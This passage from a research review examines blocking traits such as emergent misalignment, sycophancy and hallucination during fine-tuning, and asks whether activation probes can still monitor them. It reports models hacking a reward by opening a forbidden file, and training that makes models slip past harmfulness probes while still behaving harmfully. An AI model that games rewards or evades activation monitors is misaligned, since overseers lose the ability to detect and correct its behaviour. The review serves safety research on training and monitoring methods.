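Most of the drop in harmful compliance happened at steering strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. So the vector strongly affected what the models learned, but it mainly reduced harmful compliance rather than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers weakens refusal and that steering counteracts this. The vector may partly represent a willingness to answer anything, which would help explain why it protected refusal so much better than honesty. Each result comes from a single run, and a second safety benchmark showed a smaller improvement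 in the Qwen models.

### Learning new facts and training on harmless data

Hallucination was easier to prevent when the training answers were true. In follow-up experiments from September 2025, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 differently worded conversations for each fact. They suspected that learning unfamiliar facts could also make a model more likely to state things it hasn't learned, since neither new facts nor invented ones match what it learned before.

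Before training, the model answered about 6% of questions about these facts correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93%. Preventative steering at a strength of 1.25 returned hallucination to its original level, a score of about 20, and accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector while the trained model answered controlled hallucination equally well but cut accuracy to 37%.

The training data may explain why these results differ from the failures above. Learning to reproduce invented answers is almost bound to make a model more prone to hallucinate, whereas a model can learn true facts without that effect. But the data may not be the whole explanation, because Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, while Grant et al. and Tang et al. steered at only one.

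Steering doesn't always make the intended task harder to learn. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of exactly correct answers on FoQA, a harmless question-answering task, rose from 42.5% at a steering strength of 1 to 48.9% at a strength of 5, averaged over five runs each. The paper doesn't establish why, but suggests that the vector may reduce overfitting.

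Chen and Arditi also steered the model while training it on data that doesn't teach the unwanted traits. One dataset contained correct medical answers, and another contained the model's own answers. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With steering, malice stayed at zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.

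This is some of the best evidence that steering teaches a model to compensate for the vector. The model's own answers contain almost nothing new to learn, so there was no new trait for steering to prevent or relocate. The traits still fell below their original levels, as the simple model predicts when the vector adds more of a trait than the data contains. But these experiments measured behaviour, not activations, so they don't show whether the model lowered its activations along the vector or learned to respond less to the vector.

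## When does a block hold?

A block seems most likely to hold when the model can fit the training data equally well without the trait. This explains several experiments in which a blocked concept never came back, but it fits less well with the experiments on emergent misalignment, including the most successful one.

### A projection that held for two epochs

The best evidence that a blocked trait doesn't always relocate in a language model comes from Nadaf, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice using LoRA adapters. Throughout training, Nadaf used a projection to remove a persona subspace from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. The subspace was computed from the original model and had at most four directions per layer. Nadaf switched the projection off for testing.

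| Training | Misaligned answers after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 27.7% | 25.3% |
| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0% | 0.024% |
| Random subspace of equal rank projected out | 27.5% | – |

The one-epoch figures combine three training runs, with 2,100 answers per row. The 0.024% is one misaligned answer among 700. Without a block, misalignment reached 30% a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so the model had plenty of time to learn the trait in the usual way. The block also held when Nadaf used extreme-sports data, where misalignment fell from 25.9% to 0.0%.

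Removing another heavily used subspace might also have prevented misalignment. The random control can't rule this out, because a random subspace contains very little of what the model uses, whereas the persona subspace carries a measurable share of each activation. Nadaf did rule out one such explanation, that the effect came from the persona subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's default assistant character. Misalignment stayed at 0.0% in a further run that excluded this overlap from the projection.

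Projecting out the subspace during training worked better than the subspace's role in a finished model would suggest. When Nadaf projected the same subspace out of an already misaligned model while it answered, misalignment fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Much of the trait may therefore depend on other representations after ordinary training, yet the model trained under the projection didn't end up using them. Nadaf notes that the projection may simply be less effective when applied after training.

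### Did the model learn anything?

The projected model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it was trained on. We can't conclude much from this, because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment score as the broad misalignment, so any change that makes all the answers more aligned will push the narrow score to zero. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the perfect score that a model trained on harmless data kept under the projection. The training loss would better show whether the model had fitted the data.

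A less favourable explanation for the 0.0% is that the model may have learned the trait by another route but shows it only while the projection is on. Setting a reading to zero raises it if it is normally below zero, as happened with the malice vector in a smaller Qwen model. If the readings in this experiment are also normally below zero, the projection made the model more reckless during training, and removing it afterwards made the model careful again. Preventative steering works in much the same way.

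Testing the trained model with the projection still on would help settle this. If the model then gave misaligned answers, the trait might have moved to other representations, with the restored component masking it when the projection is off. A control would need to show that the projection alone doesn't make the original model misaligned.

### Similar results in other models

Drake and Eberstadt found a similar but weaker effect in Qwen2.5-32B. According to Nadaf, they removed a single persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and the model still learned the intended coding skill. This is better evidence of a selective block than the financial-advice result, although about a third of the misalignment remained.

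Nadaf also reports a fall from 21.4% to 9.8% when all the weights were trained on bad medical advice. This was less clearly a training-time block, since Drake and Eberstadt say in their abstract only that they ablated the model's own direction.

Drake and Eberstadt report that concept ablation fine-tuning, which also projects directions out during training, reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. But Nadaf notes that finding the directions requires a model that training has already made misaligned, and that someone must interpret the directions before removing them, because removing the leading ones indiscriminately also destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task.

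### Blocking sycophancy in OLMo 3

Fel and colleagues blocked a trait that was a by-product of training. They trained OLMo 3 7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. In each of about 125,000 pairs, the better answer came from a large Qwen3 model and the worse answer from a very small one.

Ordinary DPO made OLMo more sycophantic. The researchers asked the model factual questions, told it that its answers were wrong, and counted how often it changed them. The training data contained almost no visible sycophancy. A judge model flagged less than 1% of the examples, and more of the flagged answers were ones DPO trains the model to avoid than ones it trains the model to prefer. Blank and colleagues, who discovered the effect, suspect that the model learns from the overall contrast between the two sources of the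 answers, a large and a small Qwen3 model. The large one is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one.

To find the sycophancy direction, Fel and colleagues compared 2,217 conversations in which OLMo abandoned a correct answer with 2,489 in which it didn't. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 17 (of 32). During DPO, they added a penalty for dependence on that direction in the model's preference between answers.

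The penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving almost all the improvement on six benchmarks. Preventative steering with the same direction worked moderately well. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and penalties on the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything. Fel and colleagues suspect those methods work only when the trait is visible in individual examples.

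The penalty worked with both a fixed direction and one refitted during training. Its success with a fixed direction matters because the theory of re-encoding suggests that a fixed direction should be easier to get around. The penalty also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. However, two other ways of penalising dependence failed in this setting, so the result doesn't extend to such penalties in general.

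The representation changed a little. The original direction's AUROC for distinguishing sycophantic replies from firm ones fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed near perfect. Part of the sycophancy direction had moved, but the behaviour hadn't returned, so the trait hadn't relocated. The probes were applied to replies written from templates, so they show that the model could still recognise sycophancy.

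### Penalties that erase the concept

A blocked concept can also disappear from a layer. Fel and colleagues saw this with their bird photographs when they applied penalties at the last layer of DINOv2 and kept updating the background direction.

Here $a$ is the activation's component along that direction, and $g$ is the sensitivity of the classifier's score to $a$. When they penalised $g^2$, the average activations for land and water backgrounds moved but stayed apart, whereas penalising $(ga)^2$, known as Gradient × Input, merged the two averages within each class of bird. In their main comparison, the most accurate penalties at this layer left even a refitted nonlinear probe near chance.

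The difference arises because the classifier on top determines $g$, while the layers below determine $a$. If the classifier is made of ReLU units, small changes in the activation don't affect $g$, so a penalty on $g^2$ sends no gradient to the layers below. A penalty on Gradient × Input does send them a gradient, through $a$.

A simplified calculation shows what decides between the two outcomes. Treat $g$ and $a$ as single numbers trained only on the penalty, and multiply the gradient that reaches $a$ by a factor $\rho$:

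$$\dot{g} = -2ga^2, \qquad \dot{a} = -2\rho\, g^2 a$$

The quantity $\rho g^2 - a^2$ then stays constant while the product $ga$ shrinks to zero. If $a^2$ starts larger than $\rho g^2$, the sensitivity vanishes and the concept stays readable. If it starts smaller, the component vanishes and the concept is erased. For example, with $\rho = 1$, starting values of $g = 1$ and $a = 2$ end at $g = 0$ and $a \approx 1.7$, whereas $g = 2$ and $a = 1$ end at $g \approx 1.7$ and $a = 0$.

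Fel and colleagues varied this factor in the real network and found a similar switch. For small $\rho$, the original probe read the background as well as it did after ordinary training, but above a threshold its performance dropped abruptly. Stronger penalties lowered the threshold, which the two-number calculation can't explain because it leaves out the task.

Whether a block holds depends on more than the form of the penalty. At layer 9, Gradient × Input left the background readable along the original direction, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

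### The argument from available alternatives

Training rebuilds a blocked concept only while doing so lowers the loss. A block therefore just has to make relearning the trait harder than learning another solution that fits the data, even if relearning it is still possible.

This suggests that a block is more likely to hold when the trait is a by-product of the training data than when the data teach the trait directly. For example, preventative steering mostly failed to stop hallucination when the training data contained invented answers.

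Whether an alternative is available also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and by updating all the weights. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full training. They conclude that the persona is a shortcut for lowering the loss, which a model with more trainable capacity doesn't need. But training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even when they updated all the weights.

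The most serious difficulty is that the alternative may fit slightly worse than the blocked feature. In the simplified model from Fel and colleagues, even a small advantage can bring the blocked feature back if training lasts long enough. Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo and colleagues describe broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss, so it may have such an advantage.

It may be possible to estimate this advantage before training. Drake and Eberstadt measured how relevant the persona was to the loss on four datasets, and ranking the datasets by this measure gave the same order as ranking them by the misalignment they caused. A random ranking would match one time in 24, so this evidence is promising but weak.

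### Not fighting gradient descent

Goodfire's pirate-speak example, in which a model gets around a block on its gradient, illustrates the broader principle that developers shouldn't fight gradient descent. On this view, it's better to change what training rewards.

A comparison on insecure code supports this. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, an inoculation prompt cut misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0%, whereas projecting out the persona direction left it at 1.6%. The prompt makes the persona less useful to learn, while the projection is meant to obstruct the persona without changing how useful it is.

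We can't tell in advance from this principle which methods count as fighting. Projecting out a reckless persona while training on reckless advice looks like a clear case, yet Nadaf's block held for two epochs. Goodfire's essay also argues that large networks learn everything their data imply, whether or not developers want it. If so, a model might learn the trait even when it has another way to fit the data.

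### When the reading trains what it reads

Another argument concerns blocks that penalise a score computed from the model's activations. Suppose the model writes a text $\tau$ with probability $\pi_\theta(\tau)$, and a probe gives it a score $c_\theta(\tau)$ for the unwanted trait. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[c_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

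Training on the first part makes the model less likely to write high-scoring text. Training on the second lowers the score of the *same* text by directly changing the activations the score is computed from, so the model can change its representation while behaving as before. Developers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number or by computing it on a frozen copy of the model.

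Opening the loop doesn't remove every incentive to get around the probe. If the model writes text that shows the trait but scores low, training will reinforce it. The same weights choose the text and compute the activations, so training that changes the text can also change the activations. Using a frozen copy of the model to score the text prevents this, but the model can still learn to write text that exploits the probe. When Fel and colleagues trained two models for a long time against a harmfulness score from a frozen copy, harmful answers stayed rare. But the answers to harmful requests turned into moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests.

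The loop also explains only the pressure from the score. Projection has no score for training to lower, but training on the task loss can still rebuild the concept.

A reinforcement-learning experiment by Fel and colleagues helps separate this argument from the one about alternatives. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles in which the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. The model could earn the full reward either by using this pattern or by opening a forbidden file to find the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

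Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The penalty worked whether or not gradients flowed through the score, so having an honest solution seems to have mattered more for behaviour than gradient flow did.

### Testing the argument

The table compares these results with earlier experiments on blocked concepts.

| Experiment | Could the model fit the data without the concept? | Did the concept return to use? |
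|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds in bird photographs, direction refreshed often | Yes, equally well | No |
| Sycophancy in OLMo 3 | Yes, almost equally well | No, over 975 steps |
| Forbidden file in number puzzles | Yes, for the same reward | No, over 150 updates |
| Small residual network under a fixed projection | No, accuracy would fall from 79% to 61% | Yes, within 100 steps |
| Bad financial advice, 20 latents penalised | Apparently yes | Yes, by two epochs |
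| Bad financial advice, persona subspace projected out | Unclear, and the narrow behaviour was lost | No, over two epochs |

The first four rows are what the argument predicts. The last two are harder to explain.

After one epoch of BLOCK-EM at moderate strength, the model still gave bad financial advice but was much less broadly misaligned, so it seemed to have learned a narrower way to fit the data. Misalignment returned during the second epoch, which suggests that the narrower solution was not as good as the broadly misaligned one.

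The narrow solution plausibly fitted slightly worse. That would make the argument less reassuring, because any by-product with a small advantage could return given enough training, and the sycophancy block may have held only because the run ended. Comparing the task loss of blocked and unblocked models after the first epoch would show whether the narrow solution did fit worse.

Nadaf's projection is puzzling for the opposite reason. If the model did fail to learn the bad advice, the loss should have kept pushing it to rebuild the persona.

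One difference is that projection is a hard constraint, while BLOCK-EM uses a soft penalty. Nadaf points to another soft penalty that failed, used by Runjin Chen and colleagues. They penalised changes in the reading along a trait direction during training, and reported that the model represented the trait along other directions instead. But a hard constraint shouldn't prevent this by itself, because projection also leaves other features unconstrained.

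How much of the trait the block covers may matter more. Removing a single direction from Qwen2.5-32B left some misalignment, while blocking a larger subspace at three layers, as Nadaf did, left almost none, although the models and data also differed. Fel and colleagues similarly found that, on chest X-rays, penalising eight directions for misleading cues worked better than penalising one.

Blocking a few more directions can remove the trait's existing encodings, so the model has to build a new one instead of strengthening one it already has. It can't stop a new encoding from forming, since thousands of directions remain. If Nadaf's block held because it removed the existing encodings, misalignment might still return in a much longer run. A good test would apply both blocks to the same model and data for many epochs, track the task loss, and test the projected model with the projection on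 and off.

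## Can a persona vector still track a trait it was used to suppress?

A persona vector computed before training can still track a trait that it helped to suppress, but it becomes much less reliable if training could lower the vector's reading by changing the activations directly. When an old linear probe failed in the experiments below, a newly fitted one could usually still detect the concept. But most of these experiments tested only whether a model could recognise a trait in text, which is weak evidence about whether a trait has moved.

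### Tracking traits when nothing is blocked

Nghiem and colleagues found that fixed directions can work well for monitoring ordinary fine-tuning. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they tracked readings for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each model, they also trained a predictor on four datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from how far the readings had moved. An estimate above 6% raised an alarm.

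They tested the alarms on 468 checkpoints (snapshots of a model during training) from three other datasets. In 217 of these, more than 6% of the answers were misaligned.

| Directions | Predictor | Misaligned checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One malice vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |

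With a linear predictor, the seven directions had about the same AUROC as a single persona vector. The best result therefore depends on the random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn from patterns across the readings. It also depends on the choice of traits. A random forest using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the misaligned checkpoints.

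The pattern can distinguish harmful from harmless training even when both shift the readings substantially. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers shifted the readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was 21% as high.

The monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, 16 triggered the alarm at the same checkpoint as the misalignment, four earlier and four later. The monitor is mainly useful to developers as a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests.

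The monitor may not work under a block, because it relies on how readings related to behaviour in ordinary runs. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of LoRA adapters, the AUROC stayed above 0.9, but the old alarm threshold missed more than 21% of the misaligned checkpoints. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibrating it didn't restore reliable detection. A block could disrupt the relationship between readings and behaviour even more. Preventative steering, for example, lowered the malice reading of a model that still gave malicious answers. The main experiments included no blocks, so a developer would need to recalibrate the monitor on blocked runs, including some in which the trait returned.

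### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues rank monitors by how much a developer has to change the original monitor. At the first level, the developer reuses the original direction. Each later level relaxes one more restriction, so its monitors can detect forms of relocation that earlier ones miss.

| Level | Monitor | Form of relocation it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original linear probe or direction | None: it finds a trait that stayed where it was |
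| 2 | Refitted linear probe, same layer | Re-encoding along a new direction |
| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe, same layer | Nonlinear encoding |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | A move to another layer, or a nonlinear code that later layers have made linear again |
| 5 | A different model that examines the text | Any form, if the trait shows in the text |

The fifth level is different in kind because a separate model judging the text can't show whether or where the trained model represents the trait.

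If a projection acts at the monitored layer, the monitor should use the activations after the projection, because those before it may still contain the old encoding.

Fel and colleagues don't claim that these levels cover every possibility. For example, a model could spread a trait across several layers or token positions, and a probe that uses only one layer or averages over tokens could miss it.

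### When the probe's score is part of the loss

The clearest evidence on old monitors comes from Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct and the edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared two ways of training against a harmfulness probe at layer 19. The first included the probe's score in the loss and let gradients flow through the activations. The second used the score only in the reward, so training could lower it only by changing what the model wrote. They fed 1,000 held-out answers to each trained model and measured how well the probes separated harmful answers from safe ones.

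When gradients flowed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or was repeatedly refitted. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the score was used only as a reward, the original probe stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, almost the same as in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty.

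A further comparison makes it more likely that the gradient was responsible. In the baseline run, the harmfulness signal reached the model only through the probabilities of the words it wrote. Adding a penalty on the original probe's score, with gradients through the activations, lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each setting used only one seed, but the effect was large and appeared in both models.

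An old probe at another layer may not work as a backup. The penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward because the gradient also changed the earlier layers.

The reward-hacking experiment, in which Qwen3.5-9B could solve number puzzles by opening a forbidden file, gave a similar result over three seeds. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on forbidden and on permitted actions. When gradients passed through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when the score affected only the reward. In every case, a refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98.

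Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold the probe uses to separate the two kinds of action, so some of the fall to 0.57 could come from a shift in all the scores, which a new threshold would correct. A uniform shift can't explain the harmfulness results, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

These experiments are only partly comparable to blocking a persona vector. An activation penalty on a trait reading also sends gradients through the activations, so it could make the vector a less reliable monitor in the same way. Preventative steering and projection have no score for training to lower, though they can change the readings for other reasons. The closest test with a trait direction is the sycophancy penalty on OLMo 3, where the original direction became only slightly less accurate.

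### Why a direction can turn while its old probe still works

In the Mistral run that took its reward from a frozen copy of the model, the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees. The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84, which is possible because the probe and the difference in average activations measure different things.

The difference of means $\delta$ is the average change in the activation when an answer is harmful instead of safe. A probe's weight vector $w$ is chosen to tell individual answers apart, so it also depends on how much the activations vary for other reasons. For a probe fitted by least squares,

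$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The probe gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot regardless of harmfulness.

How well an old probe works after training depends on the gap between the two groups along $w$, $\langle w, \delta \rangle$, relative to the spread of each group along $w$. A change in $\delta$ perpendicular to $w$ affects neither the gap nor the spread.

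For example, suppose activations have two components, and both the probe and the difference of means start as $(1, 0)$. If training changes the difference to $(1, 1.2)$, the difference rotates by about 50 degrees, but the gap between the means along the probe is still 1. The old probe works as well as before if the spread along it hasn't changed.

If the difference had changed direction but kept its original length, the gap along the probe would have shrunk to 0.64 times its original size. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, that would lower an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.77. The measured AUROC was 0.84, which suggests that most of the original signal along the probe remained and that training added a new component in another direction.

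A large angle between an old persona vector and a refitted one is therefore not enough to show that the old vector has stopped tracking the trait. The developer also needs to check how well the old vector separates examples with the trait from examples without it.

A persona vector is a difference of means, so it may be a worse monitor than a probe trained on the same examples. But it may be the better direction to block, because penalising the difference of means worked better than penalising a probe's direction in Fel and colleagues' bird experiments. This suggests blocking the persona vector and monitoring with a separately fitted probe.

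### Frozen and continuously updated probes

Fel and colleagues based their harmfulness experiments on a method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026). The method uses probes as the only signal for improving behaviour. The model writes answers, a probe scores their activations, and training lowers the score. A second term in the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

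When the probe stayed frozen, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Libon and colleagues found that the scores for harmful and harmless answers had both dropped, which moved the harmful ones below the fixed threshold. A new linear probe could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama, about the same as before training.

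This is one of the better examples of a monitor failing while the unwanted behaviour continues. But a uniform drop in the scores wouldn't mean the trait had moved, since the old direction would still rank the answers correctly and only the threshold would be wrong. If Fel and colleagues' results carry over, a uniform drop also can't be the whole explanation, because they found that the old probe's ranking got much worse even when the training probe was fixed.

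Continuously updating the probe reduced harmfulness much more. Training with updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest, raising its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe. After training, new linear probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to their levels in the original models.

Those figures come from the best layer in each model, so a monitor at a layer chosen in advance might do worse. They also come from the same kind of data the researchers used to fit the probes. On the separate honesty test, dishonesty probes had an AUROC of 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Most of that weakness existed before training, and refitting the probes on the same data wouldn't fix it.

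The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, but this rotation is hard to interpret because very different probes can work equally well. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes on different samples from the same model and the same kind of data. The average cosine between them was only 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

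### Retrained probes in a toxicity study

Wehner and Fritz tested training against probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on toxic comments while penalising a frozen probe's toxicity score, and they backpropagated this penalty through the model's activations. This is closer to blocking a trait than the harmfulness experiments are, because the training data directly rewarded toxicity.

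The penalty barely limited the rise in toxic answers, which went from 22% to 38% without it and to 35% with it, a difference of three answers on 100 test prompts. The probe used in training reached an AUROC of 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after training without a penalty, and a retrained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the probe's scores without changing their order much, so a new threshold would restore most of the accuracy. But because the penalty had so little effect, these results don't show that a probe can still detect a trait after it has been used to suppress it successfully.

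Wehner and Fritz also tried preference training, in which a probe chose the better and worse answers but no gradients passed through it. Toxic answers fell from 23% to about 15%, and retrained probes reached 0.926 to 0.992. When a text classifier chose the answers instead, toxic answers fell to 11%, but retrained probes reached only 0.770. They suggest that using a probe to choose the answers favors keeping the features the probe detects.

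That explanation is speculative. The study used one seed, and successful training leaves fewer toxic answers to learn from. At a toxicity rate of 11%, only about 55 of 500 answers are toxic. Fel and colleagues also used text-based scores to train against harmfulness, and their original probe stayed at 0.86 to 0.87.

The studies agree more about refitted probes than about original ones.

| Study and concept | How the probe affected training | Original probe afterwards | Refitted linear probe |
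|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, harmfulness | Gradients through the score | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Fel and colleagues, reward hacking | Gradients through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Fel and colleagues, reward hacking | Reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Libon and colleagues, harmfulness | Gradients through a continuously updated score | – | 0.85–0.90 |
| Wehner and Fritz, toxicity | Gradients through a frozen score | 0.94–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |
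| Wehner and Fritz, toxicity | Choice of preferred answers | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |

The reward-hacking rows show balanced accuracy, and the others show AUROC. The original toxicity probes may have held up so well because the pressure on them was weak, as the small change in behaviour suggests. The differences in models and data could also matter.

High scores from a refitted probe don't show that a trained model still has the trait. For example, when a user asked one of Libon and colleagues' trained models how to make a bomb, it replied with a harmless recipe for a "bomb" dessert. A refitted harmfulness probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

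### A procedure for checking a blocked model

None of these studies fully tested for relocation in a model that still showed a trait after a persona-vector block. Their methods can be combined into a complete test that starts with behaviour and examines the model's internals only once it is clear what needs explaining.

The developer should first check whether the model shows the trait in coherent answers, using several system prompts and questions from inside and outside the training domain. Even if none of 300 independent answers shows the trait, the true rate could be about 1% (with no cases found, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers).

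A low trait score can also hide other failures. In Libon and colleagues' best models for harmlessness, at most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many of the remaining responses were disrupted text. If the behavioural tests show no sign of the trait, the later steps can show whether the model still represents it, but they can't establish that the trait moved to other representations.

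The next step is to compare the original persona vector with one refitted on the trained model, using new examples, and to do the same for a model trained without the block. If the old vector no longer separates the examples even after its threshold is adjusted, but the new one does, the trait may have been re-encoded. Adjusting the threshold rules out a simple shift in the scores.

Refitting needs examples with and without the trait, and each way of getting them has a weakness:

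- The developer can feed existing labelled text to the trained model. Fel and colleagues did this for sycophancy, using conversations from the model before preference training. It works even if the trained model never shows the trait, but it mainly tests recognition.
- The developer can instruct the model to show the trait, as in the usual recipe for persona vectors. The resulting direction may differ from the one the model uses when it shows the trait without being asked, and it can also depend on the model's persona.
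- The developer can collect answers in which the model shows the trait unprompted. These are the most relevant examples, but if only 1% of answers show it, finding 200 of them takes about 20,000 answers.

The developer should repeat the comparison as training continues, since the original harmfulness probe in Mistral kept getting worse in a longer run.

If the refitted linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe at the same layer may still find the trait. It needs the same comparison with an unblocked model. With few examples, the probe may learn accidental patterns or miss real ones. It can also miss information spread across tokens if its input is an average over the whole answer.

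The developer should refit probes at each layer, because training can make the old ones less accurate even at layers far from the one it targets. Testing many layers makes a lucky result more likely, so the developer should pick the best layer using one set of data and report its accuracy on another. Even then, probes that each read a single layer can miss a trait that is readable only by combining several layers.

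The earlier steps look for a trait the developer already has in mind. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for changes without specifying them in advance. They fed 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning to a model before and after it was fine-tuned, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averaged differences into related words. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

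An AI agent that had the activation-difference results and could put five questions to both models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have those results identified it for 39%.

This method could reveal an unexpected side effect of a block, but it is better at identifying the subject of the training data than at detecting a trait. A model trained on risky financial advice might produce words about stocks whether or not it had become broadly misaligned. The traces were weak or absent after broad chat training, and the agents largely failed when the fine-tuning data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. An average can also miss a signal that appears only in certain answers. After preventative steering, the average might mostly reflect the constant shift that the model learned in order to cancel the added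 vector.

*Intervene on what the earlier steps found.* The last step is to check whether the model uses what the probes found, by changing the suspected representation while the model answers. One option is to replace only the component along a new direction with its value from the original model:

$$h' = P h_{\text{original}} + (I - P)h_{\text{trained}}$$

Here $P$ keeps only the component along that direction. When Minder and colleagues used this method on their activation differences, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, which suggests that the models were using those directions.

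For a blocked trait, this replacement should weaken the behaviour, while the same change along the old direction or a random one should weaken it much less. If the block has shifted the model's normal readings, as preventative steering can, it is safer to hold the component at its average over the trained model's own harmless answers.

Developers can also swap layers between models to find where blocking a trait direction changed the behaviour. Fel and colleagues took an OLMo model that had become sycophantic during preference training and replaced groups of five consecutive layers with the same layers from the model trained with a sycophancy penalty. The best groups, which ended at the penalised layer or just after it, produced about three quarters of the full reduction in sycophancy. Replacing single layers after the penalised one did not reduce sycophancy.

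A negative result from any of these interventions is hard to interpret. The model may have two routes to the trait, so disabling one leaves the behaviour unchanged. It may also encode the trait nonlinearly, in which case there may be no single direction to replace. An intervention that stops the trait by making the answers incoherent doesn't show that it targeted the trait's representation, so the developer has to measure coherence and ordinary task performance at the same time.
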